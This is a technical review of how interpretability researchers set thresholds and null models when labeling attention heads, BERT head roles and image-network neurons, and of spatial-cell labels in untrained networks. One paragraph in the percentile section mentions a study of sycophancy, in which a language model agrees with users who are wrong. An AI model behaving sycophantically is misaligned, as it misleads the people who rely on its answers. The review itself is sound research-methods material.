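Uniform attention gives only an average score, and a test also requires an estimate of how far above that average a head can score by luck. Aoyama and colleagues encountered this problem when training small two-layer models with context sizes (the number of tokens a model can read at once) from 4 to 2,048. The models with contexts of 4, 8 and 16 tokens had high prefix-matching scores that barely improved during training.

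The researchers simulated chance with a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which makes every way of dividing attention among the tokens equally likely. To beat chance at the 0.01 level, a head needed a score of 0.72 with a context of 4 tokens, 0.35 with 8 and 0.16 with 16. They concluded that induction heads do not form at these three context sizes. With a fixed cut-off of 0.15, they would have concluded the opposite for the 8-token model, where even uniform attention scores 0.159.

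The 0.01 level applies to a single head, but Aoyama and colleagues tracked the best of the 16 heads in each of these models. If 16 heads attend at random and independently, the chance that at least one exceeds the limit is 15%. Correcting for this would only strengthen their negative conclusion for the three short contexts, but it would matter to anyone using such a limit to claim that an induction head has appeared.

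The simulated null becomes very easy to exceed in longer texts. With fresh random weights at each position, high and low scores largely average out over a block of 50 tokens, and the 0.01 limit falls to about 0.019. Real heads, however, have attention patterns that persist from one position to the next. In the repeated-block test, the target is always exactly R − 1 tokens back, so a head that attended 49 tokens back regardless of content would score a perfect 1 on blocks of 50. Varying the block length would reveal such a head.

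An untrained network makes a more realistic null, because its heads do have such habits. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) found that the highest prefix-matching score in a randomly initialized model was 0.076. The researchers then replaced one layer's output with that of the same layer in a partly trained copy, which had already learned the previous-token heads that induction heads rely on. The highest score among the still-random heads in later layers rose to 0.122, so a cut-off of 0.1 would have labeled an untrained head "induction". The heads that responded most to the replacement were also among the top five for prefix matching in the fully trained model, which suggests that some heads start with a slight tendency that training strengthens.

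*Borrowed Geometry* points out that Gemma 4 does not use the standard scaling of attention scores, so a randomly initialized copy puts nearly all of its attention on one token instead of spreading it widely. Comparing the trained model with that copy would mix the effect of training with the effect of the scaling, so the study added a random network with standard scaling as a second control.

Null models protect against false positives, but the induction score also misses some heads. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured a version of the score on ordinary text in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 and found heads in the middle layers that match loosely related tokens instead of identical ones. One head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", its rhyme. Because "gleam" had not occurred before, this attention added nothing to the head's score, although the head copied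 the attended token as an ordinary induction head does. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a head does no induction.

### Choosing a cut-off

Researchers set the cut-off in four main ways: as a fixed score, as a multiple of uniform attention, as a percentile of all heads, or through a statistical test for each head.

A fixed score is the simplest cut-off, but it becomes stricter as the text gets longer. The cut-off of 0.15 in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is about three times uniform attention in that study's short texts. It would be 11 times uniform attention with blocks of 50 tokens, and more than 200 times with blocks of 1,000.

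Induction scores also depend on the kind of token. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) tested SpiritLM, a model that handles both text and speech, on random text tokens, random speech tokens and a mixture. The pattern of high-scoring heads was similar for all three, but the scores varied in strength. A fixed cut-off could therefore label different numbers of heads on speech and on text, even if the heads ranked in the same order.

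Setting a cut-off as a multiple of uniform attention adjusts it for text length. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* uses 30 times uniform attention as the cut-off for labeling a head and 50 times for including it in an induction circuit. In the paper's 256-token texts, these are about 12% and 20% of a head's attention. The rule fails in short texts. With a context of 16 tokens, 30 times uniform attention is more than 1, the highest possible score.

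The 50-fold cut-off came from one model, Pythia-410M, in which ablating all the heads above the cut-off reduced performance on the induction test to zero. In three larger models checked later, heads above the cut-off accounted for 94% to 100% of the ablation effect. The best cut-off still differed between models. It was between 10 and 30 in Pythia-1B and 100 or more in OLMo 1B.

The same study also estimated a noise floor by measuring attention to random positions instead of the correct target, with 500 draws per model. If no head preferred the correct target, about 1% of heads would exceed the 99th percentile of this null, but between 4.7% and 27.3% did, depending on the model. That percentile was less than twice uniform attention in every model, so a head could exceed it with only a very small preference for the correct target. In Pythia-1B, about 33 of the 128 heads exceeded it, but only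 three passed the 50-fold cut-off, and those three produced 94% of the ablation effect.

### Percentiles fix the label share

A percentile cut-off adapts to any text length and any model, but like the 10% cut-offs for inactive heads, it fixes in advance how many heads will pass. Chen and colleagues used one while studying sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user who is wrong. They had found ten heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that carry the user's stated opinion, and wanted to check that these were not ordinary induction heads. They counted a head as an induction head only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of all 1,024 heads on both the prefix-matching score and a copying score, which measures how much a head's output favors the correct next token over 512 random ones.

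By construction, about 51 heads pass each cut-off. The same would be true in an untrained network, or in a model where 300 heads performed induction. *The Anxiety of Influence* (Balogh, 2026) reports 16 induction heads among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. A 95th-percentile rule could label at most about seven of them, however high the other nine scored.

Only the number of heads that pass both cut-offs can carry information, and in Llama it was seven. If the two scores were unrelated, the expected number would be

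1,024 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.6

The probability of seven or more is then about 1%, so the scores are probably related, as we would expect if some heads both find the target and copy it. A 90th-percentile rule would have produced a different count, so the result does not show that the model has seven induction heads.

None of the ten opinion heads passed both cut-offs. This alone is weak evidence that they aren't induction heads, because only seven of the 1,024 heads can pass, and ten heads picked at random would all fail 93% of the time. Their copying scores are better evidence, since all ten were near zero. The same heads also responded when they had no answer words to copy, because the user had described the answer in other words.

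*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues against using a copying score to define induction heads. It cites an earlier pruning experiment in which total copying capacity fell almost steadily as researchers removed heads, starting with the weakest copiers. If nearly every head copies to some degree, the score does not distinguish induction heads well from other heads. The paper therefore uses prefix matching alone, which makes "induction head" a label for a head's attention pattern rather than its mechanism.

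### Overlap between two sets of heads

The comparison of seven heads with 2.6 is an example of an overlap test, which asks whether two methods select the same heads more often than chance would. The shuffling test in *Borrowed Geometry*, which found all four important Gemma heads among the 38 of 192 with the highest copying scores, is another. A direct calculation gives the same probability. If someone drew four heads at random, the first would be in the top 38 with probability 38/192, the second with probability 37/191, and so on:

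38/192 × 37/191 × 36/190 × 35/189 = 0.0013

This calculation is the hypergeometric test. Shuffling takes longer, but a program can repeat an analyst's choices on every shuffled data set. Allowing the best of three scores left the probability unchanged, and allowing the best of three cut-offs raised it only to 0.0037. Allowing both raised it to 0.0133.

These figures still don't account for how the four heads were selected. The study named a head only if it was important in an ablation and also had a top-38 copying score. The ablation experiments covered four tasks, and the one or two most important heads for each task made five different heads in all. The fifth was excluded because it ranked only 114th for copying. Testing whether the four named heads are in the top 38 therefore partly repeats the rule that selected them. It is fairer to ask how often at least four of five random heads would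 rank in the top 38, and the study gives that probability as 0.006. If allowing for the choice of score and cut-off also raised this probability tenfold, it would be about 0.06, above the usual limit of 0.05.

Neither the hypergeometric test nor the shuffle accounts for depth. Within layer 26 of Gemma, heads with higher copying scores were, if anything, less important for a robot-control task. The study therefore presents its overlap as a pattern across the six layers it examined and does not use it to predict which head within a layer will matter.

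In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) used a null that accounts for depth. The study examined audio language models, which are existing text models extended to process sound. Das gave each audio model a recording of six speakers, asked about one of them, and selected the 100 heads whose attention to the recording shifted most with the question. Das then used a written version of the task to select 100 heads in a text model with the same layout, and compared the two sets.

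| Audio model | Total heads | Shared heads | Expected, ignoring layers | Expected, with layers matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 1,024 | 66 | 9.8 | 24.5 |
| Ultravox | 1,024 | 71 | 9.8 | 19.9 |
| SALMONN | 1,600 | 74 | 6.3 | 19.5 |

If layers are ignored, the overlap expected by chance is 100 × 100 divided by the total number of heads. The layer-matched figure is the product of the two sets' head counts in each layer, divided by the number of heads in that layer and summed over layers. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, the first method gives 9.8. If both sets are spread evenly over the same 16 layers, each has 6.25 heads per layer, and the second method gives 16 × 6.25 × 6.25 / 32, or 19.5. An overlap of 20 would therefore be about what chance predicts, even though it is twice the figure that ignores layers. For the observed overlaps, ignoring layers would have made the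 chance level two to three times too low, but they are so large that the conclusion holds either way.

Das used the same null to test whether the timing of the attention measurement affects which heads are selected. In the image model Bunny, one set of 100 heads was selected by attention at the last token of the prompt, and another by attention while the model was writing its answer. The two sets shared 72 heads, against 22.4 expected by chance with layers matched. Timing therefore made only a moderate difference.

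An overlap can also be smaller than expected by chance. Das compared the 100 selected heads with the 100 that put the most attention on the speaker in question, however much they attended to the other speakers. The two sets shared 69 heads in Qwen2-Audio but only four in Ultravox, fewer than the 9.8 expected when layers are ignored. In Ultravox the two sets are about 17 layers apart on average, so depth alone could explain the small overlap.

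### Hypothesis tests for heads in BERT

Researchers were testing heads separately before most work on induction heads. The practice comes from research on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Its base version has 144 heads, which researchers sorted into roles, such as "local" for heads that attend to nearby words and "syntactic" for heads that link grammatically related words. Each role had its own rule. Voita and colleagues, for example, called a head local if its strongest attention fell on a neighboring token at least 90% of the time, and syntactic if it beat a simple position-based guess by at least 10%.

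Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, proposed a single score for all roles, the sieve bias. For each word, they listed the tokens that a head with a given role should attend to, and called this list a sieve. The sieve bias is the head's average attention per token inside the sieve, divided by its average attention per token over the whole text. A head with uniform attention scores 1. If two separator tokens in a text of 20 tokens together receive 30% of a head's attention, the average inside the sieve is 0.15, the overall average is 0.05, and the score is 3. The sieve bias is a multiple of uniform attention, like the one in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*.

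Pande and colleagues then tested whether each head's mean score over all possible texts exceeded a chosen threshold. They scored each head on a sample of texts and used a one-tailed z-test, which divides the difference between the sample mean and the threshold by the uncertainty of that mean. A head got the label if the p-value was below 0.05. One head averaged above 3 but failed the test because its scores varied so much between sentences, though it would have received the label in earlier studies that relied on averages.

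The test accounts for uncertainty about the mean, but a few extreme sentences can still earn a head the label if the sample is large enough. Suppose a head scores 1 on 90% of sentences and 25 on the other 10%. Its mean is 3.4 and its standard deviation is 7.2. With 100 sentences, the p-value for a threshold of 3 is 0.29 and the head gets no label. With 1,000 sentences, the p-value is 0.04 and the head gets the label, although it shows no preference in 90% of sentences. Reporting the share of sentences above the threshold would reveal that only a minority produced the high mean.

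The 0.05 significance level also applies separately to each combination of head and role. If all 144 heads had true means exactly at the threshold, about seven would pass for each role. But most of Pande and colleagues' p-values were close to 0 or 1, so correcting for multiple tests would probably have changed few labels.

A more serious problem is that a head can reliably attend to the right word without tracking grammar. A verb and its subject often appear together in texts, as "dog" and "barked" do, so a head that has only learned frequent word pairs will look as if it tracks subjects. *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that many of the highest-ranked "syntactic" heads in BERT and the related model RoBERTa highlighted frequent pairs whether or not the words were grammatically related.

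They built two controls:

- In random word substitution, one word of the pair changes its form so that the sentence becomes ungrammatical. "Members introduced legislation" becomes "members introduction legislation", which keeps the meaning of the words but breaks the grammar.
- In random label matching, the sentence stays as it is, but the label links a word to a randomly chosen, unrelated word in the same sentence.

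A head that tracks grammar should do well on the original sentences and badly on the controls. Ma and colleagues lowered the ranking of heads that did well on both. The new top five heads identified grammatical relations in ordinary sentences as well as the old top five had. On sentences with rare word pairs, their accuracy was 9.2 percentage points higher in BERT and 4.1 higher in RoBERTa. They also identified false relations in the control sentences about 12 percentage points less often in both models.

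The controls also made the rankings more stable. With both in place, rankings of BERT and RoBERTa heads on sentences of different lengths and structures had correlations between 0.75 and 0.96, compared with as low as 0.22 without them. However, word substitution would lower the ranking of a head that recovers the intended grammar, as a reader can by guessing that "members" is meant to be the subject of "introduction".

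### The "Bloom filter" heads of GPT-2

In Balogh's study, an attention head passed a strict test but later lost its label. Balogh proposed that some heads work like Bloom filters, checking whether a word has appeared earlier in the text. A Bloom filter is a compact data structure for checking whether an item is in a set. It always detects an item that is in the set, but it sometimes gives false positives, which become more common as the set grows.

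The detector used 100 groups of sentences, in which a word was repeated, replaced by a synonym or replaced by something unrelated. Selectivity was the attention from a repeated word to its first occurrence, divided by the attention from a new word to a random earlier position. To pass, a head needed a selectivity above 3, an average attention above 0.05 on the first occurrence, and a miss rate below 10%. Four of GPT-2 small's 144 heads passed, with selectivities between 51 and 146. The next highest selectivity was 2.7, so the exact selectivity threshold made little difference.

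All four heads had p-values below 10⁻²⁰, compared with a threshold of 0.00035 after Bonferroni correction for 144 heads. None of 10,000 random groups of four heads matched the average selectivity of these four. A randomly initialized network had no such heads.

Balogh then tested whether the false positive rate increased with the number of distinct words in the text, as it would in a Bloom filter. For the head L3H0 (head 0 in layer 3), the rate followed the theoretical curve almost perfectly. But texts with more distinct words were also longer. When Balogh fixed the length at 200 tokens and varied the number of distinct words, L3H0 had a false positive rate of 100% throughout, even with five distinct words. Three ordinary heads used as controls did the same. Balogh relabeled L3H0 a "prefix-attention head", which attends to earlier text in general.

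The Bonferroni correction could not have revealed this. It was used to test whether L3H0 attends more to repeated words than chance would explain, and that result still holds. The label also included an explanation of why the head attends to repeated words, which could be tested only with an experiment that separated text length from the number of different words.

Two results count against the new label. On natural text, L3H0 still attended 15 times as much to repeated words as to others. In another experiment, its false positive rate fell from 59% for very similar words to 0% for dissimilar ones. A head that attended to all earlier text would not show this drop. The fixed-length test may also be too crude to show which label is right. It counts a false positive whenever a new word puts more than 0.1 of its attention on the earlier text. If that text includes the first token, any head that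 uses the first token as an attention sink will fail, which could also explain why all three control heads had false positive rates of 100%.

One of the three remaining heads, L1H11, fits the Bloom filter formula with an R² of 1.0, meaning that the curve accounts for all of the variation. This is weaker evidence than the R² suggests, because the formula has two adjustable parameters and only two of the five data points are informative. The other three are at the 100% ceiling. The formula does not describe the other two heads, which had false positive rates of 4% or less at every load.

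Balogh also argues that these heads form a separate category, because none of the three is among the 16 induction heads or the 11 previous-token heads. But three heads drawn at random from the 144 would avoid all 27 of those heads 53% of the time. All three are also among the top four heads for attention to duplicate tokens, a category that researchers had already described.

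## Concept labels for neurons in image networks

Automatic labels for neurons in image networks name what a neuron responds to in a picture, such as dogs, windows or the color brown. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method that much later work builds on, often with its original thresholds.

### How Network Dissection assigns a label

The method applies to convolutional networks, in which a neuron runs the same small filter over every position in an image. The neuron's output is therefore a coarse map of activations instead of a single number. Bau and colleagues compared these maps with Broden, a collection of images in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, from colors and textures to objects and whole scenes. The program labels a neuron in four steps:

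1. It finds the activation that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
2. It enlarges each activation map to the size of its image and marks the pixels above that cut-off.
3. For every concept, it computes the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels that are both marked and labeled with the concept, divided by the number that are either. The sums run over all images that have labels of the same kind.
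4. It gives the neuron the concept with the highest IoU if that IoU exceeds 0.04, and counts the neuron as a detector for the concept.

An IoU of 0.04 is a loose match. If a neuron's marked area and the area labeled "dog" each cover 1,000 pixels, they reach this IoU with only 77 pixels in common. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls this threshold "surprisingly low" and points out that Bau and colleagues do not explain it. Even the best neurons they show reach an IoU of only about 0.3.

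But the threshold is well above chance for any single concept. If a neuron marked 0.5% of pixels at random, its expected IoU with a concept would be below 0.005, however much of the images the concept covered. The threshold of 0.04 is at least eight times that.

Bau and colleagues also asked people to check the labels. Raters saw the 15 image regions that activated a neuron most and judged whether the label described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, they approved 71% of the program's labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they approved 37% and 82%. The check covered only neurons for which raters had already accepted a human description. This requirement excluded 62 of the 256 neurons in the last layer.

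### Rotated axes and untrained weights

Each neuron is one axis in the space of a layer's possible activations. If a trained layer holds information about concepts such as dogs, almost any direction in that space might match some concept as well as a single neuron does. To test this, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places, so that each new axis was a mixture of all 256 neurons. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

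The rotation removes no information, because the next layer could undo it. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, retrained the top layers of such a network with and without the rotation. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. The paper also repeated the rotation ten times on each of two networks, and the number of concepts dropped in both.

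The control estimates how many concepts arbitrary directions in a trained layer would match, which is about 20% as many as real neurons match. This 20% is not a false positive rate, because some mixed axes do respond to dogs, using information the layer still encodes from training. The control does not identify which of the original labels are wrong, and chance matches could add to the counts for both real neurons and mixed axes.

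A network with random weights can be used to measure how many labels appear without any training. Bau and colleagues included an untrained AlexNet but showed its count only in a chart. They also tracked a network through training and found that object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 of 300,000 steps. Another of their networks, trained to color black-and-white photographs, never received color as input. It had almost no color detectors, which suggests that the method rarely assigns color labels to neurons that cannot detect color.

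La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, label neurons with short logical formulas, such as "black OR blue OR grey". When they applied their method to untrained networks, it produced only unions of colors, or colors mixed with broad concepts such as "sky". They call these "default labels". A default label on a trained neuron is poor evidence that the neuron has learned a concept.

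### The best of many concepts

Network Dissection compares each neuron with 1,197 concepts and keeps the best match, so a neuron has 1,197 chances to pass the threshold of 0.04. If a neuron that responds to nothing in particular has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing on any one concept, and the concepts are independent, it has an 11% chance of passing on at least one. About 29 of 256 such neurons would then get a label. If the chance per concept is 1 in 1,000, about 179 would.

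*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf et al., 2023) uses AUC instead of IoU, which makes the inflation easier to calculate. AUC is the probability that a neuron is more active on a random image with the concept than on a random image without it, so chance is 0.5. One of the paper's test sets has 50,000 images, 50 in each of 1,000 classes. For a neuron unrelated to any class, the AUC for a single class varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.041, and the highest of the 1,000 AUCs averages 0.63. A score of 0.63 would have a p-value below 0.001 for a class chosen in advance, but it is typical for the best of 1,000 classes, where only a score above about 0.66 would be unusual at the 5% level.

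Bykov and colleagues report a p-value for each winning concept, but their test treats the concept as if they had chosen it in advance. All the labels in one of their examples have p-values below 0.005. With their 1,000 classes and 473 broader categories, an unrelated neuron would reach that level by chance, in the right direction, for about four concepts. Many real scores are too high for this to explain. One neuron has an AUC of 0.96, nearly 20 standard deviations above chance, for a label about trucks and recreational vehicles that fits 0.3% of the images.

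For Network Dissection, a shuffled-activation null would correct for the search:

1. Keep every image's concept labels, but give each image the neuron's activation map from another image, chosen at random.
2. Recompute the IoU for all 1,197 concepts and record only the highest.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Compare the neuron's real best score with the 1,000 recorded ones.

Every shuffle repeats the same search, so the shuffled scores are inflated in the same way as the real one. The shuffle should move whole maps rather than single pixels. Activations form patches, and scattering their pixels would give nearly the same low IoU every time, which almost any neuron could exceed. Moving whole maps also preserves position. A neuron that responds to the top of every picture overlaps with "sky" whatever the picture shows, and because that overlap would remain after shuffling, it would not count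 as evidence for the label. The p-values would still need a correction for the number of neurons. With 1,000 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, so in a layer of 256 neurons the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5% would accept either no labels or at least six.

Longer labels make the search larger. La Rosa and colleagues compared single concepts with formulas of three concepts. The mean IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.08, which they attribute to the length of the formulas, but the standard search for these formulas scored an average of 39,656 candidates per neuron. Their own faster search scores only 129 and finds the same best formula, because it rules out the other candidates without scoring them. A null model would therefore still have to allow for the full search.

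Some studies build the correction into the method. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (2022) compares the search for concepts with the search for disease genes, and proposes testing each candidate against random directions and adjusting the p-values. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which studies networks for tabular data, uses a formula instead of shuffling. The paper measures selectivity, the share of a neuron's total association score that falls on one concept. If neurons and concepts are unrelated and there are C concepts, the probability that selectivity exceeds s is (1 − s)^(C − 1). With 100 concepts, the average selectivity is 1%, and a neuron needs a selectivity of about 7.4% to pass a Bonferroni correction. The formula assumes that scores are independent, but the scores for related concepts such as "dog"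 and "animal" would not be.

### Checking labels on new images

Scoring the label on new images also removes the inflation, because the researcher has fixed the label before computing the new score. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) tested the labels of 64 neurons this way. It counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of new images of the concept activated the neuron. Thirty-two labels met this threshold, and 29 of those 32 neurons were also significantly more active on images of the concept than on other images.

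This criterion sets no limit on how often other images activate the neuron. The "snowy mountain" neuron was active on 95% of snowy mountains but also on 53% of other images. If 1% of photographs showed a snowy mountain, fewer than 2% of the photographs that activated the neuron would show one. Some neurons are even active less often on images that match their label than on other images. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024), a neuron with the machine-made label "dining" was active on 7% of dining images and 50% of the others.

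### How labels change with the thresholds

The share of unrelated images that activate a neuron depends heavily on what counts as active. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) measured this share at several cut-offs. For a neuron labeled "central reservation" (the strip between two lanes of traffic), 85% of unrelated images from Google produced some activation. At cut-offs of 20%, 40% and 60%, the share fell to 58%, 20% and 3% respectively. The share also varied with the source of the images. For the "building" neuron, 43% of unrelated Google images produced some activation, compared with 11% of those from the research dataset ADE20K.

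In Network Dissection, the activation cut-off also affects which label a neuron gets. Zhou and colleagues varied the share of positions marked as active from 0.25% to 4%. The program found fewer objects when the share was below 0.5%, and gave more neurons color and texture labels when it was above 0.5%. At the strict cut-off, one neuron responded to paintings and another to horses, but at looser ones the best label for both was "brown".

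Part of this shift follows from how IoU is calculated. If a neuron marks 0.5% of pixels and a color covers more than 12.5% of them, the IoU cannot reach 0.04 even if every marked pixel has that color. If the neuron marks 4% of pixels, even a color that covers every pixel can reach 0.04. A strict cut-off therefore rules out common colors regardless of which pixels the neuron marks.

La Rosa and colleagues divided each neuron's activations into five ranges, from lowest to highest, and labeled each range separately. In ResNet18, 93% of the lowest ranges and 37% of the second-lowest got default labels, compared with 1% or fewer of the top three. Yet the lowest range had the highest average IoU, 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the highest range. Large areas overlap by chance, so two unrelated masks that each cover 40% of the pixels have an IoU of 0.25. An IoU threshold of 0.04 works for the top 0.5%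 of activations but would accept almost any label in the lower ranges.

Looking only at the top activations also makes neurons seem more specialized than they are. An earlier study by Mu and Andreas found that 31% of neurons respond to unrelated concepts at their highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues inspected all five activation ranges of 128 neurons by hand and put the share at about 85%, although they caution that such judgments are subjective. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), masking the lower ranges changed the network's predictions about as much as masking the highest activations did.

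The overlap threshold mainly affects how many neurons get a label. Bau and colleagues found that changing it altered the number of detectors in every network but left the ranking of the networks stable. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) still uses a threshold of 0.04 and counts 407 of 512 learned directions in ResNet18 as interpretable, but this 79% share applies only at that threshold.

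### Testing the scores themselves

A threshold is only useful if the score it applies to falls when a label gets worse. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores for this property. They first showed that the scores share a common form, s(a, c), where a lists the neuron's activations, one per input, and c records whether the label fits each input. Evaluations such as asking raters about top images or computing IoU on labeled pixels differ in the function s, the source of c, the inputs, and whether each entry stands for an image, a pixel or a word.

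They then damaged correct labels in two ways:

- In the missing-labels test, they removed the label from a random half of the inputs it fits. This imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats.
- In the extra-labels test, they added the label to random other inputs until it fitted twice as many. This imitates a label that is too broad.

A good score should fall both times. Oikarinen and colleagues put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and required a drop of more than 0.001. A score passed if it fell by that much for more than 90% of neurons, both in real networks and in simulations of neurons that match a concept perfectly.

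| Result | Scores |
|---|---|
| Passed both tests | Correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 score, area under the precision-recall curve |
| Failed the missing-labels test | Precision, difference in mean activation, inverse AUC, inverse balanced accuracy |
| Failed the extra-labels test | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUC, correlation on a sample weighted toward highly active inputs |
| Failed both tests | Accuracy, rank correlation |
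| Borderline | Weighted pointwise mutual information, inverse area under the precision-recall curve |

Recall here is the share of the neuron's activating inputs that fit the label, and precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the neuron. The "inverse" scores swap the roles of neuron and label.

The IoU in Network Dissection passes, but the human check of the method's labels resembles recall because raters saw only the most active regions. Recall is popular because people need to rate only the active images, while IoU and correlation require labels for all images.

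Bykov and colleagues score labels by inverse AUC, which favors narrow labels. This bias appears in their results, where the highest scores usually went to single-class labels when concepts had no minimum size, and fell when labels had to be broader. For the truck neuron, the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.82 as the share of images that fit the label rose from 0.3% to 1.6%.

Random damage might not resemble real mistakes closely, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tried broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. Each score got the same pass or fail result as before.

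### A concept in 1% of images

Oikarinen and colleagues trace most failures to rare concepts. In the extra-labels test with a perfect neuron, accuracy drops by exactly the concept's frequency, which is 0.1 for a concept in 10% of inputs but only 0.0001 for one in 0.01%. IoU drops by 0.5 at any frequency. Accuracy counts as correct every input where the neuron is inactive and the label does not fit. IoU excludes these inputs, which make up nearly the whole dataset when the concept is rare.

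For example, a set of 10,000 images might contain 100 that show a Dalmatian, 100 that show other spotted dogs, and 1,000 that show animals of any kind, including these dogs. A neuron might be active on exactly the 100 Dalmatian images.

| Label | Images that fit | Accuracy | Recall | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dalmatian" (correct) | 100 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Spotted dog" | 200 | 99% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
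| "Animal" (far too broad) | 1,000 | 91% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| "Violin" (unrelated) | 100 others | 98% | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |

The first three labels have the same recall. Accuracy ranks "violin", which is completely wrong, above "animal", which fits every image that activates the neuron. IoU and correlation rank all four labels sensibly.

A score that ranks labels well still needs a sensible threshold. "Animal" has an IoU of 0.10, so it would pass a threshold of 0.04 if the concept list had no entry for Dalmatians or spotted dogs. For a neuron that matches a concept perfectly, that threshold accepts any label up to 25 times as broad as that concept. The two tests don't address the best-of-many problem, which inflates IoU and correlation as well.

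Oikarinen and colleagues state that passing both tests does not show that a score is good. Cosine similarity passed, but it depends on a neuron's average activation, which has no functional importance. In one network, they measured how well each score separated correct labels from incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding 1 to every activation cut the result for cosine similarity from 0.90 to 0.04 and did not change the result for any other score.

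Oikarinen and colleagues ran the same comparison on several networks, using neurons whose correct label was known. Correlation had the highest average, 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87 and the area under the precision-recall curve at 0.84. IoU averaged 0.81, barely more than precision at 0.80, although precision had failed the missing-labels test. Most of these neurons are in the final layer, where each one represents a class the network was trained to recognize. They warn against relying too strongly on the ranking, because neurons in hidden layers may be systematically different.

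Bykov and colleagues checked labels on final-layer neurons, each of which has a known class. In three networks that sort images into 1,000 classes, Network Dissection named the right class for only 19% to 20% of these neurons, compared with 73% to 87% for their own method. In two networks that outline objects pixel by pixel, Network Dissection was right about 95% of the time. Guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time, so Network Dissection did far better than chance in the first three networks, even though about four in five of its labels were wrong.

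## Place cells and other selective units in untrained networks

Neuroscientists also label cells by scoring their activity and applying a threshold. In and around the rat hippocampus, they have found place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot; head-direction cells, which fire when it faces a particular direction; and border cells, which fire when it is near a wall. The prevailing view is that these cells form an internal map for navigation. Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for the same cell types in image networks that had never learned to navigate, including networks with random weights.

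### Spatial cells in object-recognition networks

Luo and colleagues built a virtual laboratory and moved a camera through a 17 × 17 grid of positions in a square area inside it. At each position the camera took 24 pictures, turning 15 degrees between them, for a total of 6,936. The researchers mainly studied VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to recognize objects in photographs. They repeated the work with ResNet-50, another convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer, and also ran all three architectures with random weights.

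They mapped each unit's activity over the square and applied criteria from earlier work on spatial cells:

- A place unit has at least one field, a patch of high activity, that covers at least 10 pixels of the map and at most half of the area.
- For head-direction units, the program draws an arrow in each of the 24 directions, as long as the unit's average activation in that direction, and averages the arrows. Equal activity in all directions cancels out, so a long average arrow means strong tuning. The methods section gives no minimum length.
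- A border unit has a border score above 0.5. The score compares activity within three grid steps of a wall with activity in the center, and uses whichever of the four walls gives the highest result. If the comparison has the common form (wall − center) / (wall + center), a score of 0.5 means that activity near the wall is three times as high.

Many units in VGG-16 met these criteria, in both early and late layers. Most units responded to a mix of spatial properties, often place and direction together. The paper shows the shares in pie charts without percentages, and its text reports that untrained networks contain such units without saying how many. It therefore establishes that training is unnecessary for these labels, but not how much training adds to the number of units that qualify for them.

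Luo and colleagues also tested how much spatial information each layer holds by fitting a linear regression that predicts the camera's position, direction or distance to the nearest wall from the layer's activations. In the main comparison, they fitted it on 30% of the positions and tested it on the rest. All the networks, trained and untrained, did much better than strategies that ignore the picture. One such strategy, always guessing the center of the square, misses by about 40% of the square's width on average. The untrained VGG-16 was less accurate than the trained one.

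To see whether the labeled units supply this information, the researchers ranked units by each spatial score, removed the highest-ranked ones and fitted a new regression to the rest. Removing even a large share of the units hardly changed the errors, and removing equally many random units had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest regression coefficients raised the errors much more. The units that matter most to the regression are therefore not the ones with the strongest spatial scores.

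This experiment shows that the information is redundant. After every removal, the researchers fitted a new regression, which could use the remaining units, including many with weaker spatial tuning. The result does not show whether the original regression relied on the labeled units.

### Why random weights produce spatial units

Two pictures taken a step apart look much alike, and random filters preserve that similarity. One such filter is a unit that multiplies each pixel by a random weight and adds up the results. If the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution centered on zero, then over many draws the correlation between the unit's responses to two pictures equals the pictures' cosine similarity, which is 1 for pictures with the same pattern of pixel values and 0 for unrelated ones.

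Suppose the unit is active only when its sum is more than 1.5 standard deviations above average, and its sum at one position is 2 standard deviations above. The unit then has a 90% chance of being active at a neighboring position whose picture has a similarity of 0.95, and a 17% chance at a distant position with a similarity of 0.3. The active positions therefore tend to form patches, and a patch of the right size counts as a place field.

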